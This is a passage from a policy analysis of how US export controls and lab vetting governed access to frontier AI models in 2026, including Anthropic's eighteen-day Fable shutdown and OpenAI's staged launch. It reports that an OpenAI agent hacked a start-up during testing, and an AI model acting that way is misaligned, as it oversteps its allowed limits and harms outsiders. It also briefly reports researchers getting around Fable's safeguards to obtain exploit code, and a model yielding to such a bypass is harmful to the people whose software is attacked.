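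OpenAI's criteria are now less objective than those it promised in April. The company now also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgment. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software might score very well or very badly, depending on who reads the application.

As with flagged accounts, labs have good reason to hide how they detect fraud but less reason to hide why they refused an applicant. An applicant who learns that her certificate has expired, or that the name on it doesn't match her account, can correct an honest mistake, and an impostor learns little he couldn't have guessed.

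Appeals are limited too. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and advises them to submit stronger evidence, but those who don't know why they were rejected may send the same evidence again. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The users who lost their Daybreak access in August through OpenAI's own fault could not appeal.

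Labs could answer much of this criticism without helping attackers. They could publish approval rates and waiting times by size of organization and by country, which would show whether small firms fail more often. They could also have refusals reviewed by someone who had no part in the original decision. A reviewer from outside the company would be more convincing, but the lab would have to trust that person with its fraud signals. For Specialized Access, the US government might also have to agree.

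## What happens when a government restricts access

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose for themselves who could use their newest models. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying it couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a launch at the government's request. If Anthropic's explanation is right, an identity check might sometimes let customers keep a model they would otherwise lose.

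### A voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary way for the government to examine new models before their release. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it and so counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework that would let a developer:

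- ask the government whether a model under development was covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- choose those partners together with the government

The 30-day limit was shorter than the one the government first considered. The Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026) reported that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days.

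The order did not call for labs to identify their ordinary customers, and it stated that its section on new models did not authorize a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power instead.

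### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

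Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. That evening Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

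Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

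The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted it on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the requirement still applied to Fable. On 30 June he withdrew it for both models. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day, but was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos for the rest of its Glasswing partners.

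OpenAI's launch was also on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. The Stack cited a Bloomberg report of 20 partners. By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI therefore waited about 12 days for clearance, at the time when a new model earns its best margins if Ball is right about cost recovery.

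### How voluntary the review became

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the pathway in the June order. S&P Global (2026) reported that he was answering a congressman who doubted that the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler also said that, unlike ordinary export licences, letters like the one to Anthropic don't need sign-off from other departments.

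The government's role then spread from new models to the labs' lists of vetted users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the framework itself, or whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. He works for the Center for American Progress and also wrote its August article, so both articles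 give the same person's opinion. But Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, had reached nearly the same conclusion in June, when he wrote in Hyperdimensional of "de facto involuntary licensing".

The label describes the pressure on labs better than the law. Labs have no legal duty to ask for approval, but they know what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI did what the government asked and was able to launch broadly within two weeks.

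By December, ordinary customers could again use both companies' newest general models. OpenAI had planned the same kind of staged release for GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic and the government now jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, the top tier of its cybersecurity programme. Officials therefore have much more influence over who gets a model early or with fewer safeguards than over who can subscribe to a chatbot.

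### Whether Anthropic could tell its users apart

Anthropic said it suspended everyone's access because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". S&P Global gives the same explanation, as does Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Both may have relied on Anthropic's account.

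The available information about Anthropic's ID checks supports the claim. Anthropic says that only a small subset of users had to show ID and that it accepted driver's licences, which usually don't show citizenship. So it probably couldn't have sorted even its verified users by citizenship.

Nationality alone also didn't determine who could legally use Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules' definition of a foreign national excludes lawful residents of the United States. An Indian engineer in Texas with a green card could therefore have used Fable legally, but a lab that checked only her passport would have shut her out.

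If Anthropic had already had a US passport or green card on file for each of its American subscribers, and had tied every login to that person, it could probably have left Fable on for them and turned it off for everyone else, because Lutnick's letter required a licence only for foreign nationals. It is harder to say whether this would have worked for customers other than individuals, and the judgements in this table are rough.

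| Customer | Could verification have kept Fable available? |
|---|---|
| American with a personal subscription | Probably, if the lab had seen a passport |
| Indian citizen with a green card | Probably, if the lab knew about the green card |
| Subscriber in Tokyo with a Japanese passport | No |
| US firm whose staff are all citizens or green-card holders | Probably, with a separate login for each person |
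| US firm with developers in Canada | Only for its American staff |
| US firm using Fable through a cloud company | Only if the cloud company or the firm did the checking |
| US shop whose public chatbot runs on Fable | Only if the shop checked its visitors |

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, is a real example of the fifth row. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). If Anthropic had verified the company and let its American staff continue, the Canadians would still have lost the model their product depended on. Such a firm could give the work to other employees, but a small one might not have any who could do it.

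Automated use is harder to restrict. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign staff might reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that passes their requests along. For instance, an American engineer might connect Fable to a company's bug tracker, and a colleague in Warsaw might then file a bug that Fable answers. The lab would see only the American's API key. The law firm advised its readers to trace every integration that could call one of the models, which takes much more work than checking employees' passports.

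Anthropic would also have had to keep its own foreign employees away from the models, a problem that verifying customers would not have solved. If those employees helped run Fable or respond to attacks on it, the company might have struggled to serve even its American customers safely.

The threat of criminal penalties also makes mistakes more serious for a lab. If ten million users had shown documents and the check had wrongly accepted 0.1% of them (both figures are invented), 10,000 foreign nationals would still have had access without a licence. A lab's lawyers might prefer a complete shutdown to that risk, unless Commerce had said in advance how much checking was enough.

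The length of the shutdown is another reason to doubt that missing identity data was the only obstacle. The order took effect immediately, which explains why Anthropic cut everyone off on 12 June, but not why Americans still had no access to Fable on 29 June. An identity check that takes a few minutes could have readmitted willing Americans with passports within days. Anthropic hasn't explained the delay. It may have expected a quick settlement, since it described the order as a misunderstanding, or it may have feared errors.

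### Approving organizations instead of people

Under the government's partial solution, Commerce approved organizations rather than checking each person's nationality, so an approved organization's foreign employees could use Mythos too. This suited large employers, because a power company with engineers from a dozen countries didn't have to split its security team by nationality.

If Commerce was willing to trust a French engineer because of her employer, then nationality, as used in the June ban, was a crude stand-in for the risk that officials cared about. They seem to have found a verified business, with someone responsible for its staff, more reassuring than American citizenship. But this route excluded independent developers and every company not on the list, even if they were American.

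### Verification as insurance

A lab might check everyone in advance so that it could keep serving Americans through another ban. That would be expensive insurance against an 18-day shutdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $100 million a year, half of it from Americans, and that a compulsory check drives away 10% of that revenue. The check costs the lab $10 million a year. During an 18-day ban, it saves the American half of the remaining $90 million, which comes to about $2.2 million:

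$45 million × 18/365 ≈ $2.2 million

The model would have to be under a ban for about 81 days every year before the check paid for itself in this way.

A voluntary check is a better deal for the lab. It could invite customers to prove their status early and promise them continued access under any future control that allowed it. If customers who provide 30% of the American revenue accepted and nobody left, the lab would save about $740,000 in an 18-day ban and lose almost nothing in ordinary times. Businesses that rely on the model would have the most reason to accept.

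The lab could also wait for a ban and then offer the check to anyone who wants the model back. Fewer people would give up at that point, since the alternative is no access. The lab would need some notice, however. If Lutnick had given Anthropic a week, Anthropic could have asked American customers for documents before cutting anyone off.

None of these arrangements helps customers abroad. If foreigners provide half of a model's revenue, the lab loses that half even with perfect verification.

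### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic's public figures don't show how much revenue it lost. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, points out that the two available revenue readings were about two and a half months apart, too far to isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. It adds that Fable had been available to customers for only three days, hardly long enough for them to depend on it. Many could also go back to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would have kept some of their spending.

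FutureSearch tried to estimate the effect of the controls with a financial model. When the controls ended, its pessimistic 90-day valuation of Anthropic rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures show how one forecaster's view of the risk changed and are not evidence of lost sales in June.

Individual customers could suffer much more than these totals suggest. A start-up whose developers can't work for three weeks may well lose ground to competitors. Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its lawsuit, though a company asking a judge for urgent help has every reason to use such words.

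The shutdown also had security drawbacks. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, and so did the organizations that had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. For two weeks, the ban on foreign nationals prevented American defenders from using a tool that the government later decided they should have.

### What it bought

Anthropic's tests suggest that the ban prevented little harm from the reported technique. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that the company asked for the single exploit demonstration could produce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An attacker who lost Fable could have used one of those. In the break-even rule, r, the share of harm prevented, would be close to zero for that technique.

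Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers had reported. Officials might reasonably have worried that someone would find a more serious bypass, since Fable and Mythos share an underlying model that Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". That evaluation is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how likely a more serious bypass was.

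Anthropic responded to the government by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The new filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so honest customers are still slightly inconvenienced.

The filter works the same way for every user, so it stops an American criminal, whom a ban on foreign nationals would have missed, and nobody has to show a passport. It suits a flaw in a model's safeguards much better than a nationality rule does. A nationality rule makes more sense against a foreign lab that is copying the model, but Anthropic's account of the June dispute is about hacking, not copying.

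### Losing ground to China, or losing control

Sacks objected that restricting American models abandons the strategy that was supposed to win the AI race. Fortune (2026) described how this might happen, with OpenAI hesitating to release its next model for fear of a similar order and foreign customers drifting towards models made in their own countries. The article noted that China has its own models, while Europe has "no real answer".

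The think tank RUSI argues that the June order showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished it. It expects this to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control, and to make developing countries rely more on open-weight models. It notes that a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a British frontier model, and that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

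Some of these projects were under way before the ban, and RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent. The projects show a demand for alternatives that another ban could increase, but not how many customers left because of this one. The risk to American security also depends on which alternative a country chooses. A British government that builds its own model takes some business from Anthropic without strengthening China, whereas a ministry that standardizes on Qwen may draw local developers into a Chinese company's community for years.

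Officials reply that some risks justify the loss. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things are "simply more important than revenue cycles", according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. The principle is hard to dispute. If a model could help an enemy shut down a power grid, preventing that would easily justify three weeks of lost subscriptions. But the principle doesn't establish whether Fable was such a model, or whether a narrower order would have been just as safe.

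OpenAI accepted its own restriction as a short-term step towards a broader launch, but wrote that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about defenders is still sound once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

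Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power to restrict models. Anthropic said in its June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set by law. The Center for American Progress agrees that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Much of the dispute is therefore about secrecy and arbitrary decisions. Unlike a private letter sent on a Friday afternoon, a published rule lets a lab prepare, for example by collecting the right documents from the right customers.

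### Whether using a model is an export

In US export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A lab that gave a foreign engineer its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) would probably be exporting technology.

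A customer who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that three BIS opinions on cloud software, issued between 2009 and 2014, treat remote use as outside export law if no technology or source code is transferred. Experts quoted by the Miami Herald took the same view of AI models.

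Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person in the world.

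Commerce could argue that giving a customer access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, because distillation could let the customer copy much of the model by collecting its answers. *Harvard Law Review* replies with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. It would be odd to treat an AI model's answers more strictly, when copying a model from them is also slow and incomplete.

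Under another theory Rozenshtein has raised, a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. Detailed instructions for making a missile part might qualify. But this theory would justify controls only on such answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole.

No court has ruled on whether Commerce had the authority to restrict access. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing that it did not, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce could therefore send another letter on the same legal theory, and a lab that received one would have to obey or risk prosecution to test that theory.

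### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would change the export statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. It was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS doesn't yet have this power, though Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

As Mayer Brown describes it, the bill gives BIS an authority but does not itself require labs to identify their customers. BIS's later rules would determine how much checking labs had to do. If BIS required licences only for users in China and companies under Chinese control, a lab could rely mostly on customers' location and ownership, as Anthropic already does. If a rule covered foreign nationals everywhere, like the June order, labs would have to ask nearly every user, including Americans, for proof of citizenship or residence.

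Other proposals deal with the models themselves. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The Center for American Progress calls that bill and the Frontier Act early attempts to address frontier risks and the government's power to restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service describes a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set rules for transparency and security testing.

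These descriptions focus on testing or stopping models, and none includes a duty to identify customers. A lab could pass every test such laws required and still let people sign up with an email address. The closest the US government has come to a customer-identification rule for AI is the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies, which did not cover people who only used a finished model.
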